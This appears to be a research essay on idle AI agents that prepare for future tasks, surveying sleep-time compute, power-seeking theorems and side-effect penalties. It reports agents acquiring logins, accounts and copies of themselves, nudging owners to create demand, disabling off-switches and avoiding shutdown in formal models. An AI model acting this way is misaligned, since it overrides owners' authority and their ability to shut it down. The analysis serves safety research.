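Whether preparation saves money depends heavily on the price assumption. Suppose a question normally takes B tokens and preparation cuts this to B/5. If tokens cost ten times as much at question time, preparing for a single question saves money as long as the preparation uses fewer than 8B tokens. If all tokens cost the same, the limit is 0.8B. An operator who pays the same price for all tokens may therefore get faster answers but pay more overall.

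The advantage of preparing was also greatest for the most predictable questions. Lin and colleagues used another language model to estimate how likely each question was, given its context, and sorted the questions into five groups by predictability. They suggest it may be better to save the computation for hard-to-predict questions until they arrive.

More preparation did not always help. Five sets of notes generally worked better than ten, and when the model could use plenty of tokens at question time, it did slightly better without preparation. The researchers suspect that the notes contained distracting material. In a test on software projects, preparation cut question-time tokens by a factor of up to about 1.5, but the prepared agent tended to edit more files, including some it should have left alone. The researchers think it did so because it had explored more of the project beforehand.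 If so, preparation is likely to affect how much an agent does as well as how fast it works.

### Preparing between a user's messages

In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant called ProAct that prepares between a user's messages. It predicts what the user will need next, scores each prediction for its value, and looks up information for the highest-scoring ones. It has to weigh the future benefit against the computing power used, interruptions to the user and the risk of making things up.

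In 200 invented scenarios, an assistant that did no preparation needed an average of 8.11 turns to cover everything essential. ProAct needed 6.91, or 14.8% fewer. An assistant that searched in the background without predicting anything saved less than 1% of turns and used about 70,000 extra tokens per scenario. ProAct used about 112,000 extra tokens but saved many more turns per token.

ProAct still anticipated fewer than half of the needs the researchers had marked as predictable. When they raised its search budget from 4 to 16, it anticipated more needs, but the number of turns no longer fell consistently. Real users are probably harder to anticipate, because the researchers built their scenarios so that one need often led to another, and a simulated user skipped any question the assistant had already answered.

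### Using the waits within a task

An agent can prepare in the same way during a task, while it waits for a search result or for a program to finish. *SpecBox* (2026) describes software that predicts which sandbox an agent will need next and starts it while the model is still writing its request. *IdleSpec* (2026), a method from researchers at KAIST, Amazon and Together AI, uses the wait for planning instead.

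While a tool is running, the agent drafts plans for what to do next. Some assume the tool will return something useful, and others assume it will fail. After each result, the agent judges which type of plan is more likely to be needed during the next wait. A random draw, weighted by its past judgements, then decides which type it drafts. When the tool finishes, the agent stops drafting and reads the result together with the drafts, which it may ignore.

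The researchers compared this with leaving the wait unused and with their own version of sleep-time compute. The first three rows of the table give average accuracy on GAIA, a set of 165 general research tasks, and on 50 questions from FRAMES that need several searches. The last row gives the share of 22 machine-learning competitions in which the agent earned a medal.

| | Wait unused | Sleep-time compute | IdleSpec |
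|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9% | 31.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2% | 29.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50.5% | 50.1% | 55.6% |
| Competition medals (Gemini-2.5-Flash) | 36.4% | 36.4% | 45.5% |

The method raised the number of competitions with medals only from 8 to 10, but it also improved accuracy with all three models. Sleep-time compute did not help on average, and it made Qwen3.5-4B clearly worse. According to the researchers, the model made up details while guessing at future questions, then later relied on those details. Lin and colleagues designed sleep-time compute for conversations with users, whose questions may be easier to predict than a tool's output.

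Two further tests help explain why IdleSpec worked. On GAIA with Gemini, planning only for success gave 44.7% accuracy and planning only for failure gave 44.0%, while a mixture of both gave 48.2%. On FRAMES with Qwen, the agent scored 65.3% when it could ignore its draft plans and 57.3% when it had to follow them, the same as with no drafts. An agent that prepares under uncertainty therefore does better if it plans for several outcomes and can drop a plan that no longer fits.

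### When general-purpose resources are the better choice

Suppose that preparing for a particular task uses 0.3 units and saves 4 units if that task arrives next. If the probability that it arrives next is p, the expected saving is 4p. Preparation is worthwhile when 4p is more than 0.3, so p must be above 0.3 ÷ 4 = 0.075.

This threshold is low because the preparation uses few resources compared with what it may save. An agent that prepared only for probable tasks would miss many chances to do useful preparation. By default, ProAct discards any predicted need with confidence below 60%. That cutoff may be sensible when a bad guess could interrupt the user or mislead the model, but it is far stricter than this calculation requires.

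Now suppose that any of twenty tasks could come next, each with a probability of 0.05. Preparing for one of them uses 0.3 units and saves only 0.2 on average, so no specific preparation is worthwhile. But the agent might also be able to obtain a resource that helps with any task, such as a sandbox that is already running. If obtaining it uses 0.5 units and it saves 1 unit on any task, the expected net saving is 0.5 units, however many tasks there are.

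A *task-specific resource* is useful for one kind of task, and a *general-purpose resource* for nearly all kinds. The next table shows the expected net benefit of each when one task is certain to arrive and is equally likely to be of any kind.

| Number of possible tasks | Prepare for one task | Prepare for every task | General-purpose resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
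| 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 13 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 20 | −0.1 | −2.0 | 0.5 |

If the agent has room for only one preparation, the general-purpose resource is the better choice when there are more than five possible tasks. If it has room to prepare for every task, doing so is better than relying on the general-purpose resource when there are up to eleven. With more than thirteen, no task-specific preparation is worth making.

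If an agent keeps its expected costs low, a flatter forecast, in which no task stands out, should shift its preparation towards general-purpose resources. This prediction is an inference from the arithmetic, and neither Lin and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested it, although both found that preparation works better when it targets something predictable.

The prediction depends on how likely each task is, as well as on the number of tasks. If one of the twenty tasks has a probability of 0.24 and the others have 0.04 each, preparing for the likely one has a net benefit of 0.66 units, but preparing for any of the others is not worthwhile. The chance that any task will arrive also matters. The general-purpose resource takes 0.5 units to prepare and saves 1 unit if a task arrives, so on a night when that chance is below one half, it is not worthwhile and the agent should do nothing.

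Cloud engineers already deal with unpredictable demand in a similar way. In serverless computing, a provider starts a customer's program, known as a function, only when somebody calls it. *The Serverless Computing Survey* (2021) reports that about 40% of the functions in one large set of records ran fewer than ten times a day, which leaves too little data to forecast each one accurately. As one remedy, the survey suggests preparing a shared template for functions of the same type.

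*Reducio* (2026) describes a system with three levels of readiness. A bare instance uses very little memory and can become any function. A runtime instance can run any function written in one programming language. A warm instance has loaded everything for one particular function. These levels show that general-purpose readiness can be useful, but because engineers designed them, they don't show that an AI agent would choose it without being told to.

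The calculation treats well-organised notes, money and wide permissions alike, because it includes only what the agent gives up for a resource and what the resource saves it. Theorems on power-seeking make a related argument about resources that are useful for many goals.

### Holding many positions at once

An ambulance can wait in only one place, so sending it to one zone leaves another less well covered. An agent can keep a draft about late arrivals, a summary of the house rules and a login to the booking site at the same time. The table's second column is therefore closer to the ambulance models, and the third to many real agents.

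An agent's preparation still has limits. A model has to read its notes before it can use them, and Lin and colleagues found that ten sets of notes could be worse than five. Norgren's server skips preparation when memory is short, so that preparation never displaces work in progress. These limits are looser than an ambulance's, so an agent may prepare for many unlikely tasks before reaching them.

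Copying an agent is also cheap. A second ambulance needs another vehicle and crew, but a copy of an agent needs only another sandbox and more computing time. Google's service can allocate 300 sandboxes a second in each cluster of machines. If an agent could start its own copies, cost would limit it much less than it limits an ambulance service, so the agent's permissions would matter more.

An agent's preparations can also go out of date. A draft reply becomes wrong if the guesthouse changes its check-in time, whereas an ambulance that moves to a station is still there an hour later. Norgren's server discards its prepared work whenever the underlying data changes. Notes in ordinary language are harder to check, because the software may not be able to identify which facts a sentence depends on.

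### Influencing which tasks arrive

In the ambulance models, a dispatcher's decisions do not affect where people fall ill. But an agent that can send messages may be able to influence which tasks it receives. Suppose it has drafted a new price list for the guesthouse, although there was only a 5% chance that the owner would ask for one. Drafting it used 0.3 units and was expected to save 0.2. If the agent then messages the owner to suggest new prices, and this raises the chance to 30%, the expected saving rises to 1.2 units.

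Preparation that wasn't worthwhile has now become worthwhile by the agent's own measure. The owner may be no better off, since the message took up their time and the task may not have needed doing. ProAct's objective includes a penalty for interruptions, which would discourage some of these messages. But the owner's time is only part of the problem, because the agent would also be creating the demand that justifies its preparation. An operator who measured success by how often the agent's drafts were used would reward the agent for doing this.

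Much of the available evidence comes from tests in which an agent cannot stimulate demand. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) gave language models a 26-week simulation of an electronics importer, in which they had to order stock despite hidden problems such as port congestion and failing suppliers. A random seed determined all the problems before the model started, so its actions could change only how much those problems cost. This allows fair comparisons between models, but it doesn't test what an agent does when it can stimulate demand.

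### A language model need not minimise costs

The positioning models describe what a decision-maker should do to keep expected costs down. A language model may do something else, even when it has the relevant information. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must choose how much stock to buy before knowing demand, and should buy more when the profit on each sale is high. In one experiment from *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025), the best order was 225 units when margins were high and 75 when they were low. GPT-4 ordered an average of 182 and 175, so it hardly responded to the change in margin. People in the same situation ordered 177 and 134.

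GPT-4 is an old model, but Deb and Krishnan found a related weakness in more recent ones. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5, which each identified between 84% and 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week. They then scored the models' decisions on a scale where 0 matched a simple rule that ignored every warning sign, and 1 matched a program that made good statistical use of the same information. The scores ranged from −0.23 to 0.62, and two of the four models did worse than the simple rule. The models sometimes ordered too little too late, and sometimes paid more for protection than it was worth.

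An idle agent could likewise forecast its next task well and still prepare badly. It might ignore a precaution that takes little effort, or build up far more resources than the forecast justified. The calculation in the twenty-task example is therefore a better guide to software like *GearUp*, whose code does the minimising, than to a language model that runs on a timer with an instruction to be useful. Operators can also combine the two. In the tests reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), an operations research algorithm and a language model together managed stock better than either did alone.

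An agent may prepare exactly as the calculation recommends without calculating anything. It could be following a line in its instructions, or imitating how careful people behave in the text it learned from. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's moves through a grid with the best possible routes, examined how the model represented the grid and the goal internally, and concluded that behaviour alone is not enough to establish how an agent pursues its objectives. The difference would matter if the forecast changed, because an agent that was doing the calculation would adjust its preparation, while one following a habit might not.

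## Telling preparation from acquisition

### How much to hold when holding is nearly free

How much of anything to keep in reserve depends on what it costs to have too much. For the seller in the newsvendor problem, there is an exact rule. Let c_u be the cost of having one unit too few and c_o the cost of having one too many. If the seller already has Q units and adds another, the extra unit saves c_u when demand turns out to be higher than Q and wastes c_o when it does not. The seller should keep adding units until the expected saving and the expected waste are equal, which happens when

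P(demand ≤ Q) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

If c_u is 9 and c_o is 1, the ratio is 0.9, so the seller should hold enough to meet demand nine times out of ten.

Suppose demand averages 100 units and follows an exponential distribution, so small demands are common and very large ones are rare but always possible. The best stock is then 100 × ln(1 + c_u/c_o). In the table, c_u stays at 9 while c_o falls.

| Cost of one unit too many (c_o) | Chance that the stock is enough | Best stock |
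|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 69 |
| 1 | 90% | 230 |
| 0.1 | 98.9% | 451 |
| 0.01 | 99.89% | 680 |
| 0 | 100% | No limit |

Once c_o is small, each tenfold fall in it raises the best stock by about 230 units, more than twice the average demand, however much the seller already has. If holding stock is free, the best stock has no limit, because every extra unit has some chance of being useful. Both results depend on the forecast including very large demands. If demand were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, lowering c_o from 1 to 0.01 would raise the best stock only from 180 to just under 200.

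Much of what an AI agent can hold, such as notes, permissions and unused logins, takes it almost no effort to keep. Holding these things may still harm the owner, since every spare login gives an intruder another way in. Suppose each unused unit causes a loss of 1, but the agent counts only 0.01 of it. The agent then holds 680 units instead of 230, and the expected loss, including shortages, is about 581 instead of 230. Nearly all of the 581 comes from unused units. If the agent had to count the full loss, it would hold 230 units, and the owner would not need to work out that number.

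### Power as average optimal value

AI safety researchers arrived at a similar worry in a different way. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation, because these help with a wide range of goals. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for it informally. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gave it a mathematical form.

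In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A reward function R lists the rewards, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. The researchers treat power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it in a state s, they take many reward functions, find the best the agent could do from s under each one, and average the results:

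POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy for R would collect from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that. The factor in front converts a total over all future steps into an average per step.

Suppose an agent stands in a hall with two doors. The north door leads to a landing with one end state, and the south door leads to a landing where the agent can choose among three. Once the agent enters an end state, it stays there forever. If each end state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, each of the four is equally likely to be the best, so the best one is behind the south door with probability 3/4. The power of the south landing is the expected value of the best of three random numbers, which also happens to be 3/4. The power of the north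 landing is 1/2.

Each agent in this example walks to the end state it values most, and three times out of four that takes it through the south door, even though no agent values power for its own sake.

The result does not depend on the choice of random numbers. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four end states, and 18 of them put the highest reward behind the south door. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this result for environments in which the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another. If the north door leads to shutdown, a single state that the agent can never leave, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources.

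The option that gives an agent more power is not always the best choice once the agent knows its goal. In one example, a long route leads to a place from which the agent can reach three end states, while a short route leads to only two of them. The long route gives the agent more power, 3/4 against 2/3. But with probability 2/3, the agent's favourite end state is one of the two on the short route, and taking the long route only delays reaching it.

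### When the agent does not know its next task

In the theorem, the agent knows its goal but the observer does not. An idle agent may not know its goal either, because it does not know what its owner will ask for next. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) analyse this situation in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*. In their model, a person knows the true reward function and reveals it to the agent after a random delay. Until then, the agent can only forecast it. The paper's examples include an Uber driver without a passenger and an empty restaurant waiting for its first order.

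They prove that the expected value of any way of waiting is the sum of two parts:

(average reward collected while waiting) + (expected POWER when the task arrives)

with both parts discounted for delay. If every state is equally rewarding on average during the wait, the agent's behaviour cannot change the first part. The best way to wait is then to have as much power as possible when the task arrives. An agent in the two-route example that expected to learn its goal later would take the long route, provided the extra steps cost it little, whereas an agent that already knew its goal would usually take the short one. Power is no longer only an observer's summary of what many different agents would do. It has become part of what a single agent is trying to maximise.

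The balance depends on how soon a task is likely to come. If the chance is the same at every step and equal to p, the agent should behave as though each state's reward were

(1 − p) × (average reward now) + p × (average optimal value from here on)

Readiness therefore gets more weight when tasks arrive often. If the expected wait grows without limit, readiness stops mattering and the agent should do what is best on average now.

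This mathematics is sound, but whether it applies to a persistent agent depends on three conditions. One is the range of tasks in the average, which should include only tasks that may really arrive, not every goal anyone could have. General-purpose resources have an advantage only when those tasks are about equally likely. If the next task needs the north end state with probability 0.7 and each of the south ones with probability 0.1, the agent should choose the north door, even though it leads to fewer options. Likewise, if nearly all of a guesthouse agent's tasks are bookings and questions about parking, a rented cluster of computers adds almost nothing to its readiness.

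Another condition is that every state is equally rewarding during the wait, which is rarely true. A new account costs money, and an owner who would object to it would probably object whatever the next task was. The cost and the objection lower the average reward of opening the account, perhaps by more than the added readiness raises it. But the owner's objections can restrain the agent only if its objective includes them. If developers scored an agent purely on how quickly it completed later tasks, nothing in its objective would offset the gain in readiness.

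The proof also assumes that the agent cannot affect when the task arrives. An agent that can message its owner may be able to prompt them to assign a task that suits what it has prepared.

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli wanted agents to keep many future tasks possible because this gives them a reason not to break things. They also warn that an agent that maximises its own power may stop people from correcting it, or may go where they cannot easily reach it. Scoring an agent on its average ability to do future tasks gives it a reason to keep a vase intact, but can also give it a reason to collect keys to the building.

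### Positions that power cannot rank

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defines power without taking an average. It compares the lotteries an agent could bring about from different positions, where a lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. One position gives the agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the position with more power. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or computing power might allow, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there.

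Many pairs of positions do not fit this pattern, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Position B lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each.

- An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should choose A, which guarantees success. B gives it only a 5/6 chance.
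- An agent that wants one particular outcome should choose B, which gives it a 1/2 chance. A gives it only 1/3.

An observer who knew only that an agent wanted power, and not what its goals were, could not tell which position it would choose. In the guesthouse, A is like a backup copy of the booking records, which protects against one disaster, while B is like a specialised tool that makes one kind of task much easier.

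Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because almost any goal is easier to reach with that much power. It may not help much with agents in a world with many other powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

Tarsney does not discuss idle time, but a defender of the idle-agent argument could reply that an agent that saves a spare login can still do everything it could do before. Its set of lotteries has only grown, which makes this the easiest case to rank. This reply works only if saving the login takes away no other options. If the owner finds the login and cuts the agent's permissions, the agent ends up with fewer options.

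Tarsney also shows in the same paper that free information never reduces an agent's set of lotteries and may enlarge it, since the agent can always ignore what it learns. An agent that reads a shop's refund policy may therefore gain power in this formal sense, just as one that obtains money does. This makes formal power less useful for drawing a safety boundary, because the definition explains why both can help but not which of them an owner should worry about.

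### Useful resources and resources that agents pursue

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the instrumental convergence thesis combines claims that need separate evidence. The first is that money, for example, is useful for many goals. The second is that agents with those goals would pursue it. The third, which is much stronger, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law matter too.

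Thorstad also objects to how the theorem by Turner and colleagues counts reward functions. The theorem shows what would happen if someone shuffled an agent's values among the possible outcomes, but the agent acts on the values it has. A person who meets an old woman at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but that does not make a crime likely.

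A thought experiment called Dreamland makes a similar point. Suppose a programmer replaces the single shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. By the theorem's way of counting, most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland. If real agents would enter it, adding Dreamland is an easy way to remove the danger. If they would instead recognise that Dreamland is no better than shutdown, then the number of states is not a good guide to their behaviour.

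This is a serious objection to using the theorem to predict the behaviour of agents with unknown goals. It has less force against an agent that prepares for its next task, because that agent relies on a forecast of demand rather than a count of shuffled values. No guest is going to ask for a count of sheep, so the states in Dreamland don't help the agent prepare for any likely task, but a working login to the booking site helps with many tasks that guests bring. This reply covers only agents that act on such a forecast, and only resources that are useful for the predicted tasks.

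Thorstad mainly disputes the claim about catastrophe, but an unwanted account would be a nuisance to a guesthouse owner even if the agent would never go further. Thorstad also accepts that people routinely pursue money in ordinary ways. The bank example still applies on this smaller scale, because a model that has learned to respect its owner's wishes could recognise that an account would be useful and not open one.

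To show that language models understand such limits, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, already an old model, whether it would give people tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That counts against the idea that models take every instruction literally, but a refusal in conversation is weak evidence about what an agent with a browser and a payment card will do when it starts running at night.

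### From optimal policies to trained models

Turner and colleagues' theorems assume that an agent has an optimal policy and can observe all the relevant information. They acknowledge that trained systems rarely have optimal policies and that most real tasks hide some of this information. They also point out that an option is of little use to an agent that cannot find it. For example, some policy picks the winning lottery numbers, but nobody would say that a person who buys a ticket has the power to win.

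One of their examples has two branches. The left branch leads to two end states, and an agent trying actions at random soon finds both. The right branch leads to three, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. The right branch offers more power in theory, but an agent that is still learning gets more power from the left.

Options therefore become more useful as an agent becomes more skilled. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random in this example can expect a reward of 0.50. Once it knows how to reach the three easy end states, it can expect 0.75, and once it can reach all five, 0.83. By the same reasoning, a spare machine or account should become more useful to agents as models improve, so a test on an older model may understate the incentive for a newer one.

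*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many decision procedures that are not optimal, if they are retargetable, meaning that different parameter settings can direct them towards different outcomes. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of settings that lead towards it. This answers the complaint that real systems are not optimal. But Thorstad's objection to counting still applies, because the result describes a share of possible settings, and developers do not choose settings at random.

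Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli caution that treating a reward function as the goal of the model it trains can be misleading. Training reinforces whatever computation led to reward in the past, which may or may not amount to pursuing reward. The theory gives a reason to look for acquisition in idle agents, but it cannot predict how often a particular model will do it.

### Penalising changes in ability

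Turner also proposes a remedy called *attainable utility preservation*. The agent earns reward for its task, but loses some whenever an action changes how well it could do at a set of other, auxiliary tasks:

score(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary task i if it took that action. Q_i(s, nothing) is the most it could expect on that task if it did nothing at this step, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

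The vertical bars mean that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Turner penalizes gains, even though most owners would welcome a more able agent, because otherwise the agent might disable its off-switch. Suppose an agent will soon be shut down unless it disables the switch. Disabling it preserves abilities that the agent would otherwise lose, so it counts as a gain compared with doing nothing. In a test on a small grid, an agent penalized only for losses disabled the switch, while one that was penalized for both and could look several steps ahead let the shutdown happen.

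Turner used randomly generated auxiliary tasks, and five were enough on the small grids. In SafeLife, a much larger game in which an agent can disturb living patterns, one was often sufficient. In the version with randomly spreading patterns, the agent caused 39% as many side effects as an ordinary agent and earned 11% more reward. In another version, it reduced side effects by only about a quarter. When Turner made the penalty too large, the agent stopped moving.

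Any penalty for changing its abilities would make an idle agent do nothing. The agent has no task, so its reward R is zero for every action. Doing nothing scores zero, and anything that changes the agent's abilities scores less. This rules out acquisition, but it also rules out preparation such as summarising the house rules, because preparation is supposed to make the agent better at later tasks.

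One possible solution is to choose auxiliary tasks unrelated to the agent's job. R would then be the expected saving on guesthouse work, and the penalty would depend on tasks such as trading shares.

- Summarising the house rules saves 0.4 units on guesthouse work and makes no difference to share trading, so it scores 0.4.
- Opening a prepaid computing account saves 1 unit on guesthouse work but raises the agent's ability at the unrelated tasks by an average of 3. With λ at 0.5, it scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

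The penalty would then fall mainly on general-purpose resources. The numbers are invented, and the idea would need testing before anyone relied on it. An operator would also need a way to estimate a language model's ability at tasks it never performs.

### Rewarding readiness for future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried paying an agent for staying able to do later tasks. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room can no longer put flowers in it, so it loses some of this extra reward. Leaving aside a factor for when the current task ends, the extra reward in state s is

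β × average over future tasks i of V_i(s)

where V_i(s) measures how quickly the agent could complete task i from s, and β sets how much future tasks matter.

This is close to the objective of an agent waiting for its next task, and it can make the agent interfere with people. The researchers tested it in a grid version of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. Because some possible future tasks involve the sushi, the agent took a longer path to its goal to move the dish off the belt. An agent that calculated the extra reward exactly did this in every episode, and one that estimated it with a neural network did it an average of 0.64 times per episode. An agent without the extra reward left the sushi alone.

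A guesthouse agent could do something similar by reserving the last table at a popular restaurant in case a guest asked for one. The reservation would make the agent better prepared for the next request, but it would prevent another customer from getting the table.

Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They set the reward for the current task to zero and ask whether a default policy, such as doing nothing, still earns the most extra reward. If another policy earns more, the agent has a reason to interfere that is unrelated to its task. This definition fits idle time unusually well because an idle agent has no current task to earn reward for when it wakes.

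Their solution is to imagine a second agent that has followed the default policy from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only to the extent that the imagined one could also do it. In an environment without randomness, the credit equals the smaller of the two agents' abilities to do the task. The person would have eaten the sushi by default, so saving it earns nothing. With this change, the exact agent stopped interfering, and the neural-network agent's interference rate fell to 0.05. The researchers prove that this removes the incentive to interfere when there is no randomness, but leave the general case open.

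The table shows how each scheme treats a change in what the agent is able to do.

| | Losing an ability | Gaining an ability |
|---|---|---|
| Future-task reward alone | Lowers the score | Raises the score |
| Future-task reward with a default policy | Lowers the score | No effect |
| Attainable utility preservation | Lowers the score | Lowers the score |

A default policy gives the agent no reason either to acquire things or to avoid acquiring them. If it were also instructed to be fast, it could still open an account. Attainable utility preservation would penalize that.

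The schemes also differ in when the comparison with doing nothing begins. Turner's method makes a fresh comparison at every step, which can miss delayed effects. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door on its way to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so a fresh comparison gives the agent no reason to close the door. Similarly, a persistent agent could start a free trial that turns into a paid subscription a month later. Each time it woke after that, doing nothing would lead to the charge, so the comparison would give it no reason to cancel.

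If the comparison always goes back to the start, the agent counts the subscription as its own effect. But in one of Turner's tests, agents that used this comparison rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected the reward, and then put the vase back to be destroyed, because that would have happened without them.

### A rule that needs a task

An operator might prefer a plain instruction, such as "take no more than the current task needs". This works fairly well during a task. For example, an agent translating one email does not need a year's subscription to a translation service.

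The rule has no clear meaning when the agent is idle. If having no task means having no needs, the agent isn't allowed to load even next week's bookings, and the owner loses all the benefits of preparation. If the rule refers to the next task instead, the agent has to decide how much an unknown task might need. This is the newsvendor problem again, and when holding extra units has almost no downside, the best amount to hold for an average need of 100 units is 680.

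The formal models have the same gap. When the reward for the current task is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same amount, so reward gives no basis for preferring a restrained agent to a greedy one. The limit on acquisition has to come from what the owner has authorised.

### Five questions and six cases

An owner deciding what to authorise could ask five questions about each step an idle agent might take. They are a proposal based on the arguments above, not an established test.

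- Does it enlarge what the agent holds, such as money, computing power, accounts or copies of itself?
- Does it widen the agent's access to data, systems or people?
- Does it deprive anyone else of something?
- Will it outlast the purpose it serves?
- Will it be hard to reverse?

If the answer to either of the first two questions is yes, the step is acquisition, and the agent should take it only with the owner's authority. The other three help the owner judge how much harm a step could do, whether or not it is acquisition. No single question is enough. For example, Krakovna and colleagues note that a reward based only on reversibility treats breaking an egg and setting the kitchen on fire as equally bad, because neither can be undone.

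| Step in idle time | Enlarges holdings? | Widens access? | Deprives others? | Outlasts its purpose? | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache next week's bookings | No | No | No | Unless deleted | No |
| Leave a login to the booking site open | No | No | No | Often | No |
| Install an offline translation program | Yes | No | No | Often | No |
| Reserve a machine from a shared pool | Yes | No | Yes | Unless it expires | No |
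| Start a second copy to watch the inbox | Yes | No | No | Often | Sometimes |
| Open a paid translation account | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |

Caching the bookings is ordinary preparation, because the agent is copying a file it is already allowed to read. But the copy contains guests' personal details, so it should have a deletion date.

The open login is also preparation, but it makes less sense as time passes. If a guest is due at midnight, it may save a few minutes. A week later it has no purpose, and an intruder who took over the agent could still use it.

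Installing the translation program is acquisition, though minor. An owner could reasonably approve all free programs from a trusted list in advance. If the program sent guests' messages to an outside company, the answer to the access question would become yes, and that advance approval would no longer be enough.

An agent may be able to reserve a machine for free, but nobody else can use the machine while it is reserved. A reservation that expires after ten minutes does little harm, but one that the agent renews every time it wakes up could keep other users waiting all night.

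A second copy of the agent needs approval, even if it would run for only an hour, because an owner who turns off the original may not know that the copy is still watching the inbox. This risk exists even though the copy costs little to run and can't do anything the original couldn't.

The paid account raises the most concerns. It gives the agent access to a new outside service, and the charges continue whether or not another foreign guest writes. The owner can close the account but cannot recover fees already paid or messages already sent to the provider. An agent that thinks the account would be useful should ask the owner for it. If the owner has already authorised translation services up to a monthly limit, opening the account is still acquisition, but it is within the agent's scope.

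The answers can also change when small steps add up. One forgotten login is a minor risk, but an agent that leaves one open every night has thirty after a month. Because the increase would not be visible in any single step, an owner should also compare what the agent holds at the start and end of each week.

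## What agents have been seen to do without a task

In theory, an idle agent that expects work but can't tell what kind has a reason to collect general-purpose resources, but there is little evidence on whether real agents do this. Two studies left agents without assigned tasks and recorded what they did, and a third covers more than 120,000 agents that spent idle time on a social network. Most other findings about agents that loop, stall or waste money come from agents on an assigned task, so they are useful background but not evidence of idle behaviour.

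### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, for ten cycles per run. The instructions at the start of each cycle included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Whenever the agent finished a response, the software restarted it immediately with its earlier messages and a private note it had written to itself. The agent could only store, search and delete notes and message the operator, who gave brief answers and did not start conversations.

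Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. The agent invented a project and worked through it in seven runs, experimented on its own workings in four, and philosophised about its own nature in seven.

| Model | Built projects | Studied its own workings | Philosophised about its nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
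| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

One o3 agent spent its run on algorithms that find short routes by imitating the scent trails of ants. It proposed adding a negative scent to mark routes to avoid, worked out some mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It had no way to run the program, so it traced the steps in text and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator. It began by reading its notes instead, recorded that the prediction had failed, and switched to predicting broader categories of action. An Opus agent started with the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after someone replaces every plank, then asked the same question about itself.

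Nobody had assigned these agents a task, but their instructions described each one as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. An agent that did nothing for ten cycles would have been disobeying. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what these models explore than of whether they would act without being told to.

Szeider takes the consistency of GPT-5, o3 and Opus as a sign of stable tendencies. Some of that consistency may come from the low temperature at which Szeider ran every model. A low temperature makes a model's output less random, so three runs of one model are not three independent samples.

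No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue beyond the end of its session. This is mildly reassuring, because they could have asked. Claude Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, although o3 sent only 0.7. But none of the agents could have acquired much without help, because they had no money, browser or second machine. They could accumulate only notes. At the end of a run, Grok 4 held an average of 5.7 notes and Opus 4.1 held 31.7.

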